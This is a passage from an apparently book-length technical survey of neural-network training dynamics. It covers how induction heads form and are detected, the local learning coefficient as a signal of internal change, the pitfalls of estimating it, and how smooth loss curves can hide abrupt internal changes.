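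Since the two strategies seemed to compete, the researchers tried suppressing syntactic attention only briefly. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure onset came earlier and was larger, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 0.02 nats lower. This advantage was small and had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The researchers had also chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at 100,000 steps. Stopping the suppression at around 6,000 steps, during the alternative strategy's loss drop, gave the worst networks. If suppression continued well beyond that point, the UAS spike never returned.

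### How an induction head works

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has now read "Mrs" a second time. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" at "Dursley" attends to the word before it and adds information about "Mrs" to the activations at "Dursley".
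2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current word, "Mrs", and a key from the activations at each earlier position. The key at "Dursley" now includes the information that "Mrs" came before it.
3. The query matches this key, so the induction head attends to "Dursley".
4. The induction head copies "Dursley" towards the output, which makes it a more likely next word.

A standard transformer needs two layers to form an induction head. In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" depends only on "Dursley", so a head cannot look for a word that followed "Mrs". The circuit works even on tokens in an order the network has never seen, because it does not store particular word pairs.

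Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use this last property to detect the heads. They give the network a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so that knowledge of ordinary language cannot help. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the token it should copy. If the sequence has s tokens and A(j, k) is the attention from position j to position k, the score is

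(1/(s − 1)) Σ A(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1

The second copy of token i is at position s + i, and the token that followed its first copy is at position i + 1. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far scores about 0.014 when s is 50. To count as an induction head, a head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

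### The bump in the training loss

Olsson and colleagues followed these heads through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the larger models, roughly the first 1–2% of training, and between about 1 and 3 billion tokens in the small ones. The loss fell faster during this window than just before or after it, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Because the loss was already falling before the window, this drop did not end a plateau.

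The models also improved at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This gap grew from under 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 nats after it, then stayed almost constant. One-layer transformers had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from longer context.

The losses on individual tokens changed as expected from copying. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". A general improvement in language ability would not explain why they became worse there.

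The bump is visible because repetition is common. In one large text collection, copying after a repeated pair of tokens could predict 31.7% of all tokens. In the Karel study, by contrast, the program tokens made up only about 1% of the text, and their loss drop was not visible in the average loss.

The timing of these changes is clearer in the small models, which have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens. Most of the larger models have snapshots only at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so just one falls inside the window. In those models, the heads could have formed well before or after the loss improved without anyone noticing. The researchers also acknowledge that a third change could cause both. For instance, the models may have learned at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would help induction heads and other circuits.

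### Making the circuit easier to build

If induction heads cause the bump, a one-layer transformer that can form them should have one too. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture, called smeared keys. In each head, they replaced the key kⱼ at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" even without an earlier layer.

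With smeared keys, one-layer transformers went through the abrupt change, and two-layer transformers went through it earlier than usual. The learning rate in the small models stopped rising at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window where the bump occurs, but the comparison models had the same training schedule, so the schedule cannot account for the shift. However, smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, and heads may use it for more than induction.

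The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small transformers made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not have these results for the full-scale models. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, removing a head shows that a model needs it at that checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the head's formation produced the ability. Changing the architecture gives better evidence about formation because it affects the whole course of training.

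### Three parts that depend on one another

Small changes in each part of a circuit can produce a sudden change in the whole. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using a two-layer transformer trained on a simple matching task. The network sees two images, each followed by a label, then a new copy of one of the images, and must give the matching label. Labels change randomly between examples, so memorising them doesn't help.

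The loss first stalled at 0.69 nats, the value for guessing at random between the two labels shown. Guessing at random among all five possible labels would give 1.61 nats, so the network had already learned part of the task. The loss then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

To find what slowed the network's learning, the researchers used what they call clamping. From the start of training, they gave the network the correct results of some steps in its computation and let it learn the rest. The network had only one active head in its second layer.

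| Steps supplied from the start | Resulting loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
| Everything in the first layer | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
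| The first layer and matching | Smooth, with no plateau |

They conclude that the network has to develop three abilities together: passing information from the previous token in the first layer, matching queries to keys, and copying the label. When only the matching or only the copying was left to learn, the network improved smoothly or almost smoothly. The plateau and drop appeared when it had to learn several of these together.

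The two-weight network from the previous section shows why, since the growth of each weight depends on the other. If the output weight b is fixed at 1, the hidden weight follows da/dt = 1 − a and the plateau disappears. Adding a third weight lengthens the plateau. If the prediction is abcx and all three weights start at 0.01, the loss takes about 99 time units to halve, compared with about 4.2 for two weights.

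Attention to the previous token is a common measure of progress towards an induction head, and the circuit cannot work without it. Yet supplying it perfectly from the start hardly changed the loss curve, as the second row of the table shows. A necessary structure can form before a loss drop without being the one that delays it, so showing that it delays the drop requires an intervention, not just knowing when it formed.

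Clamping also explained delays caused by the data. More kinds of image slowed only the learning of matching, while more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both changes delay the loss drop, so they look the same in the full loss curve.

Singh and colleagues also found that removing heads one at a time can make every head look unimportant. In a network with eight second-layer heads, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads could make up for its absence. With the other seven removed, that head alone reached about 98% accuracy.

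Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order in which such parts form. They reduced a similar task to three adjustable numbers, one each for output, matching and attention to the previous token. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the numbers always pass one half in that order.

The network learns the output step first because even unfocused attention returns an average of everything in the context, including the correct label. Once the network uses that average, attending more to the correct label improves its predictions. It can start to learn matching before the previous-token head exists, because unfocused attention in the first layer already retrieves a weak signal from the item before each label. Once output and matching are in place, a proper previous-token head brings a large benefit and forms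 quickly. Two of the three parts are therefore at least half-formed before the full circuit works.

Induction heads can appear suddenly even when the training data doesn't change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence for this in ordinary language modelling. It traces which training examples contributed most to induction heads and finds them spread evenly over training, although the heads' scores jumped. Masking 95% of the examples in the 100 steps around the jump did not stop the heads from developing. This fits a gradual build-up of small contributions better than a response to a few decisive examples.

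### Training without a reward for copying

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might provide most of a model's in-context learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) narrowed this claim in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two transformers with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one they left out the loss on every token that could be predicted by copying after a repeated pair. That model still read the repeated text but was not directly rewarded for predicting it by copying.

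At step 5,000, the normal model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, and the model without the reward did so 13.3% of the time. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens the researchers left out, not how many. The model without the reward also didn't form induction heads suddenly. Only one of its heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model, and that head's score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

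The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the model without the copying reward. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded such cases, the model without the copying reward scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%. The two models acquired these abilities at similar points in training.

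The usual measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, combines copying with other forms of in-context learning. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared. The loss drop therefore occurs when the model learns to copy, while other forms of in-context learning develop without a visible jump. The main comparison used one seed, but two further runs and a larger pair of models gave similar results.

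Suppressing most copying left the more abstract abilities intact, whereas suppressing syntactic attention in BERT prevented the later jump in grammatical ability. In both cases, the ability and the structure had seemed closely connected in normal training.

### Predicting the date, and the turnover of heads

The date at which induction heads form depends heavily on the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which the prefix-matching score starts to rise:

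steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. Pythia models process 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, so the formula gives about step 390, between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

According to the formula, doubling the number of sequences per step makes the heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. A structure can therefore form earlier in one run than in another when measured in steps, but later when measured in tokens, so comparisons between training setups are unreliable unless researchers report both.

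Induction heads also form after fewer training steps when sequences are longer, although in the simplified task of Muşat and colleagues, the time to form a head grows with the square of the number of items in the context. These results are compatible because a longer context in the simplified task mainly adds distracting items, while in ordinary text it also adds repeated phrases, and each step processes more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeats.

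In these models, accuracy at continuing repeated sequences rose shortly after the prefix-matching score did. Similarly, BERT's attention changed before its grammatical ability did. But the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score. Accuracy counts a prediction only if the correct token ranks first, so at least part of the lag in these models comes from the scoring rule.

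*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a small lag using a different measure, an estimate of how strongly the losses on two passages vary together when the weights change slightly. In a 14-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 100 steps, the scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before this correlation strengthened between repeated passages.

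Induction heads that form early often don't last to the end of training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head in three language models at ten checkpoints each. About two thirds of the final induction heads were already recognisable within the first 0.3–2% of training. But of all the heads in either the early or the final set, only about a third were in both. For example, if 20 heads qualify early and 12 at the end, with 8 in both sets, then two thirds of the final heads were recognisable early, but 12 of the 20 early heads dropped out.

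Xu's removal tests showed that some of the heads that dropped out still contributed to induction. The network's ability to copy can therefore stay stable while the heads responsible for it change. Tracking only the final heads back through training would miss much of the early circuit.

### Attention patterns and decodable world states

Like Gopalani and Hu's attention measure, the UAS and the prefix-matching score measure where heads attend, not what the activations encode. A high UAS shows that a head links "nests" to "builds", but a probe might still fail to recover the full parse from any single layer. The parse might also be decodable before any one head specialises in it. So the break points of these scores cannot be used to determine when a world state becomes decodable.

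An induction head only has to find one earlier token and copy it. The delay between forming the right attention pattern and reaching a finished result could be longer in Othello, because the network also has to combine many moves and account for every flip.

The tests of ability also differ. Every prediction in Othello depends on which moves are legal, so better knowledge of the board can directly lower the loss on most moves. BLiMP tests particular grammatical contrasts, many of which affect only a small share of the words in ordinary text. The capabilities onset in BERT therefore marks when one tested skill improved, after the overall loss had already begun to drop.

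Clamping could also be applied to world states. Researchers could supply an Othello network with the true board at a middle layer from the first training step and train everything else as usual. If a plateau in the loss then disappeared, learning the board would have been the bottleneck, and if it remained, the network would have been slow to learn to compute legal moves from the board. A probe alone might not distinguish these cases, because it could give the same decodability curve in both.

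In BERT, attention to grammar spiked as the loss began to drop. In the Karel study, the robot's state became clearly decodable about 19,000 steps after the loss on program tokens began to fall. The two findings need not conflict, because attention to the right tokens can improve some predictions immediately, while working out the robot's position also requires the network to combine a whole series of instructions correctly.

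## The local learning coefficient as a signal of internal change

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how the loss around a checkpoint responds to small changes in the weights. Unlike a probe or an attention score, it does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. If a network reorganises itself while its loss stays flat, the loss landscape around its weights may still change, so the LLC could show that something has formed before researchers know what it is.

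The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Take a checkpoint at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. They fill some volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε,

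V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. Some landscapes add a factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/ε, which changes much more slowly. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

For example, if a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

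| Loss | Interval for ε = 0.01 | Interval for ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ | Curvature at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 | 200 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The LLC measures how many directions the data constrain, not how steep or wide a valley is, so the first two losses have the same λ although one valley is ten times narrower than the other. A direction along which the loss rises only as w⁴ counts half as much as one along which it rises as w², and a weight that has no effect on the loss counts zero.

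When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, these contributions add up, so a network with d weights, all constrained as in w², has an LLC of d/2. Real networks have lower values because they are degenerate, meaning some changes to their weights leave the loss the same. In the two-weight network from earlier, every pair with ab = 1 gives a loss of zero. Moving along that curve does not change the loss, so the network's LLC is 1/2 rather than 1.

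### Why lower loss may come with a higher LLC

The theory's main prediction concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with each new example. A region of weights can gain probability by having a low loss or by containing many good settings. After n examples, the free energy of a region is approximately

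F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss at the region's minimum. The region with the lowest free energy holds nearly all the probability. The second term appears because, after n examples, only weights within about 1/n of the minimum loss remain plausible. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln n.

Suppose region A has a loss of 2.00 nats and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 1.99 nats and an LLC of 30. B predicts better but needs more precise weights. A is more probable when there is little data, but B overtakes it as the number of examples n grows, because the loss term scales with n and the LLC term only with ln n. The two regions are equally probable at about 19,800 examples. Under the formula, A is more than 1,000 times as probable as B at 19,000 examples, and B is more than 1,000 times as probable as A at 20,600. An 8% increase in data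 therefore moves almost all the probability from A to B, and the loss drops as the LLC rises.

Ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the loss and keeps no such probabilities, and nobody has worked out exactly how the two processes are related. For ordinary training, the free-energy argument therefore only gives predictions to test. The formula also allows a change in which the loss stays the same and the LLC falls, since this too lowers the free energy.

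### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander around a checkpoint:

1. Record the loss at the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines a step that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
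3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps, in several independent runs called chains, and record the loss at each step.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from the average recorded loss, and multiply by nβ, a number that sets how strongly the loss steers the sampler.

The estimate is therefore

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the chains − loss at w*)

The volume formula explains why the estimate multiplies the average excess loss by nβ. If the sampler visits weights with excess loss ε in proportion to e^(−nβε), and the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, then the average excess loss is exactly λ/(nβ). In a degenerate landscape the sampler easily finds weights with low loss, so the average rises little and the estimate is low.

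Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of their language model, which took about 200 hours on one GPU. They reused the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother without changing its shape.

The sampler can fail in several ways. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it never settles. If the pull back to w* is too weak, the chain moves to a better solution elsewhere.

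The method also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which is rarely true during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows how much this affects the estimate by giving an exact formula for it in a simple case. The loss is half the squared distance from the best weight, so the true LLC is 0.5. With nβ = 100, the formula gives these values.

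| Strength of the pull towards w* | Estimate at the minimum | Estimate when w* is 0.5 away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −12.0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | −9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | −0.24 |

When the sampler starts away from the minimum, it finds lower losses and the estimate turns negative, although a true LLC cannot be negative. A stronger pull towards the starting point reduces this error, but it also pushes estimates that would otherwise be correct towards zero, because the sampler hardly explores the landscape.

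The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum, which is a particular concern for loss plateaus. The two-weight network's plateau lies near a = b = 0, which isn't a minimum because the weights can always move from there to a lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the pull keeping samples near the current weights was strong enough, but they call the reason an open problem.

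### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC estimates to divide training into stages. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope was zero or nearly zero. The loss need not plateau at these points. A network is expected to pause briefly near one solution before it moves on to the next.

They applied this to a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, and to a network with about 50,000 parameters that learns regression from examples. Each of the second network's sequences contains pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The hidden weights are the world state. They are new for every sequence, and the network must infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

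| Network | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions come to match the best guess from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | The network starts to use word position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form; the LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and later tokens become easier to predict than earlier ones |
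| Language | After 17,000 | No change identified |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The network learns to answer close to zero, the best guess without examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the examples in the sequence |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Many normalisation weights go to zero; the LLC falls |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse continues and spreads to earlier layers; the LLC falls further |
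| Regression | After 320,000 | No change identified |

In the regression network, the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are also clearly visible in the loss, but the language model's boundaries are not. If the language model's stages are real, the LLC detects changes that a reader of the loss curve would miss.

Some of the matches are close. The language model's predictions came closest to token-pair statistics at about 900 steps, within 0.3 nats of the best possible value. Deleting each token's positional information barely changed the loss before that boundary but increased it afterwards.

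The induction circuit's development matches the stages less closely. Its heads started to work together during the second stage, between 900 and 6,500 steps. Hoogland and colleagues measured this from the weights alone, by checking how much a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to. They conclude that the circuit's foundations form before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. However, some first-layer heads were already attending slightly more to the previous token in that stage, so the order is not completely clear. Attention to the previous token then rose through the next two stages, continuing across the boundary between them.

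The decreases in the LLC are harder to explain. The usual example from the free-energy argument is a jump to a higher LLC, but the language model's LLC fell while previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be involved, but they did not find the mechanism.

A normalisation layer could plausibly explain the fall in the regression network's LLC. The layer rescales the activations and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. When many of these weights go to zero, the output depends on only a few dimensions. Changes elsewhere in the network then stop affecting the output, which should lower the LLC. Over the same period, the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. A fall in the LLC can therefore accompany the loss of unused parts, and does not necessarily mean that a new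 representation has formed.

### Did the researchers find the matches after the fact?

Hoogland and colleagues first located the stages and then searched for changes that coincided with them. Anyone who takes enough measurements of a network will find some that change in any stretch of training. The stages also cover the whole run, so every change falls inside one of them. The second regression stage ends at a step number 40 times higher than the one where it begins, so knowing that an ability grew during that stage gives little information about when it grew.

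Like a break point, a boundary can shift with the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time axis and how small a slope must be to count as flat. A true peak or trough of the smoothed curve stays at the same step whether the axis is linear or logarithmic, but a point where a rising curve only slows down may count as a boundary on one axis and not on the other.

Several facts suggest that the match is not a coincidence. Hoogland and colleagues fixed the procedure for each network and applied it to five training runs with different seeds. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared in every run. They also reported finding nothing in the last stage of either network, which suggests that their search did not produce a match automatically. But repeated runs show only that the LLC curve is reproducible, not that a given internal change causes its shape. Hoogland and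 colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

### The LLC of a single attention head

The evidence is better when the LLC leads to a prediction that researchers can check by other means. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measure the refined LLC of a single attention head by varying only that head's weights and holding the rest of the network fixed. They can also replace the training text with another kind of data, such as computer code, and measure how tightly that data constrains the head.

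The researchers used the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves looked alike at first but separated during training. When a standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, grouped them by shape, the groups matched the types of head that they had identified from behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads.

In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with higher LLCs than heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets. This fits the idea that the LLC reflects how much information is needed to specify a head's weights.

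Wang and colleagues then predicted that code would constrain induction heads more than ordinary text does, because code repeats variable names and syntax. They expected the reverse for heads that had memorised sequences uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct. Two induction heads with almost identical LLCs on ordinary text also had different LLCs on code, so the researchers predicted that the head with the higher value specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the model's predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters. This check rests on selected examples, but the LLC result came first and pointed to a difference the researchers had not been looking for.

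Refined LLCs can also show a head changing its role. Wang and colleagues measured the heads' LLCs on text that was generated by a one-layer transformer and contains only simple patterns. The results resembled those on ordinary text until around the third stage, when the heads became relatively less constrained by simple patterns. This was expected for heads that later became previous-token or induction heads, since they were starting to perform other functions.

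Wang and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. They trust the order of the estimates but not their exact values, so a head with a higher estimate probably has a higher LLC.

### Policy changes in a gridworld

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tested a prediction that they had derived from the theory in advance. They extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their version replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the best achievable. If two strategies differ in regret by δG and in LLC by δλ, the preferred one switches when the number of examples n satisfies

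n / ln n = δλ / δG

The formula predicts that regret should fall in sudden steps and that the LLC should rise at each one.

Their agent is a simulated mouse that must find cheese on an 11×11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They set the phase boundaries using the agent's moves instead of the LLC curve, which avoids circular reasoning. The table gives averages over 25 training runs.

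| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Second | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Third | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

As predicted, the local learning coefficient rose rapidly at each transition while the regret fell. In the second half of the third phase, it drifted down in every run, although the agent's behaviour and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this decline to an internal change in which the network settled into a simpler way of encoding the same policy. The decline was not part of the prediction, and their measurements do not identify what changed inside the network.

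The timing of the transitions also fits the formula. When delayed rewards keep more of their value, the agent loses less by taking a roundabout route, so the regret gap δG is smaller and the switch should come later. In the experiments, agents trained this way did take longer to leave the first phase. But a smaller gap also gives the agent a weaker learning signal, so an explanation that doesn't involve the LLC would predict the same delay.

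This experiment shows that a change of strategy can affect the LLC. It cannot establish when a world state forms, because the agent sees the whole grid in its input.

### Comparison with curvature

Researchers usually describe a loss landscape with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and its trace is their sum. In theory, the LLC contains information that the Hessian lacks. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, and so does a loss that doesn't depend on w, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 0.

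Hoogland and colleagues tracked two measures of curvature in the regression network, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, but these showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose again while the LLC was falling.

That comparison rules out two summaries of the curvature, not curvature as a whole. A few steep directions can dominate both the trace and the largest eigenvalue. For a loss that is exactly quadratic, Ji and colleagues show that the sampling estimate is

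½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

where μᵢ are the curvatures and s depends on the sampler's settings. Each direction with a large sμᵢ adds about one half, however steep it is, so the formula roughly counts the steep directions.

For example, suppose one direction has a curvature of 10,000 and a hundred others have a curvature of 10. With s = 1, the LLC estimate is about 46. If the hundred directions flatten to 0.1, the estimate falls to about 5, a drop of 89%, while the trace falls by only 9%. An LLC estimate can therefore change much more than the trace even when the landscape has only ordinary curvature.

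### Estimates in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues examined how well the sampling method works at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They note that other researchers have applied LLC methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Their study adds a mechanism that they had identified independently, on a task where the model had to close nested brackets of four types. By intervening on the model's activations, they had shown that 26 of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks perform this task.

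In their first sweep, the sampler moved far from the checkpoint. In a sample of conditions, it typically moved the weights by almost five times their typical size. For the final model as a whole, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56, close to the 10.83 nats of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With the standard settings of a reference implementation, the weights still moved by about three times their size, and most of the estimates were negative. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to hold the weights in place, the loss no longer affected where the sampler went.

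A sampler that wanders this far can produce a convincing but misleading curve. If it ruins the network's performance at every checkpoint, the average loss along the chains is always about the same. The estimate is then a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss, so it rises whenever the loss falls. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.99 between their whole-model estimate and the loss. Assuming a constant average chain loss of 9.8 nats accounted for 92% of the variation in the estimate, or 49% without the first 2,000 steps.

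The same effect could in principle produce the opposing steps that Elliott and colleagues saw, with the LLC rising as the regret falls. It would not explain why their LLC drifted down at constant regret, or why the language model's LLC fell during its third stage. These two results therefore give more reason to trust the estimates than the others do, even though they fit the simple theory least well.

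Ji and colleagues therefore made a second set of measurements, accepting only weight changes that left the predictions almost the same. Within that region, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The contribution that in theory distinguishes the LLC from the Hessian was typically about 0.03%.

The researchers compared these local measurements with the importance of each of the 144 parts, measured by the effect of removing it. Changes in a part's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was 0.50 when they replaced the part's own importance with the median across all parts, so most of the match came from a trend that the whole model shared. A measure that counts steep directions was more specific to each part, with a correlation of 0.40 for the part's own importance and 0.13 for the median.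 But its correlation with the growing importance of the 26 parts that close the brackets was only 0.09. The researchers suggest that these parts grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained, which a count of steep directions cannot show.

### The LLC and a decodable state at the same checkpoints

Hoogland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Elliott and colleagues mainly compared the LLC with behaviour, attention patterns and weights. Ji and colleagues also compared it with the results of a linear probe. Closing a bracket correctly depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched, and the probe predicted how far back that bracket lies, which is part of the sequence's hidden state. The probe's R² rose from 0.03 to 0.68 over training, so the model learned to encode this distance. Nesting depth would have been a poor choice because a probe could already predict it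 from the untrained model with an R² of 0.86.

The table gives correlations with the probe's accuracy across the 154 checkpoints. For measures taken on each of the 144 parts, it gives the median.

| Measure | Over the whole of training | After removing the overall trend with time | Changes between neighbouring checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling estimate of the LLC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Curvature of the predictions | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
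| Effect of removing the part | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Loss on closing brackets | −0.37 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

The sampling estimate follows the probe much better than the loss does over the whole run, and the match remains after the trend with time is removed. But the correlation almost disappears in the last column, which is the one relevant to timing. The intervals in which the state became easier to decode were not, in general, the intervals in which the estimate rose. Noise in both measurements would weaken this correlation, so the result does not prove that the two changes are unrelated.

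The sampler used for the estimates in the first row left the neighbourhood of the checkpoint, so even the correlation of 0.75 is not evidence about the local landscape that the LLC describes. When Ji and colleagues used measurements that stayed close to the checkpoint, the correlations between changes in the landscape and changes in the probe's accuracy were between −0.08 and 0.04.

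## Abrupt changes inside smooth loss curves

The LLC is one way to look for internal changes that don't show up in the loss curve. Another is to split the loss into parts. The aggregate loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if the loss on each small group of tokens falls abruptly.

### What averaging does to a sudden change

A change lowers the aggregate loss by the share of tokens it affects multiplied by the average fall in loss on those tokens. If a network's loss suddenly falls by 0.5 nats on 2% of tokens, the aggregate loss falls by 0.01 nats, which nobody would notice on a curve that starts near 11 nats and ends near 3.

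If all the tokens are divided into 50 groups of this size, and the loss on each group falls by 0.5 nats over 1,000 steps, one group after another, the aggregate loss falls by 0.5 nats over 50,000 steps in a straight line. It would look the same if the network improved slowly on every token at once.

Real changes would be less evenly timed. If they are similar in size and start at random times, the slope of the aggregate curve depends on how many are in progress at once. With an average of m in progress, the slope typically varies by a fraction 1/√m of its mean. That is 50% for four changes, which would leave visible bumps, and 10% for a hundred, which would look fairly smooth. A smooth curve is therefore evidence against a few large changes, but not against many small ones.

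How visible a change is in the loss curve depends on its speed as well as its size. Suppose the aggregate loss is already falling by 0.01 nats every 1,000 steps. A change that lowers the loss by another 0.01 nats doubles the slope if it takes 1,000 steps, but steepens it by only 10% if it takes 10,000.

In ordinary text, few tokens may depend on any one hidden state of the world. For example, a story may mention that a key is in a drawer, but only a handful of later words will depend on where the key is. A network could suddenly learn to track such locations with almost no effect on its average loss. By contrast, induction heads leave a visible bump in the loss curve because copying helps predict a large share of tokens.

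Othello is at the other extreme, since the legal moves depend on the board at nearly every turn. If better knowledge of the board improved predictions by 0.5 nats on 95% of moves, the aggregate loss would fall by almost 0.5 nats, and an abrupt change would be hard to miss. But the network could learn the board square by square. If representing one more square correctly improved 5% of predictions by 0.1 nats, the aggregate loss would fall by only 0.005 nats, and 60 such changes at different times would look like a gradual decline. A smooth loss curve in Othello is therefore evidence against a sudden improvement in how the network uses the whole board, but not against sudden changes in how it represents single squares.

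### A theory of learning in small jumps

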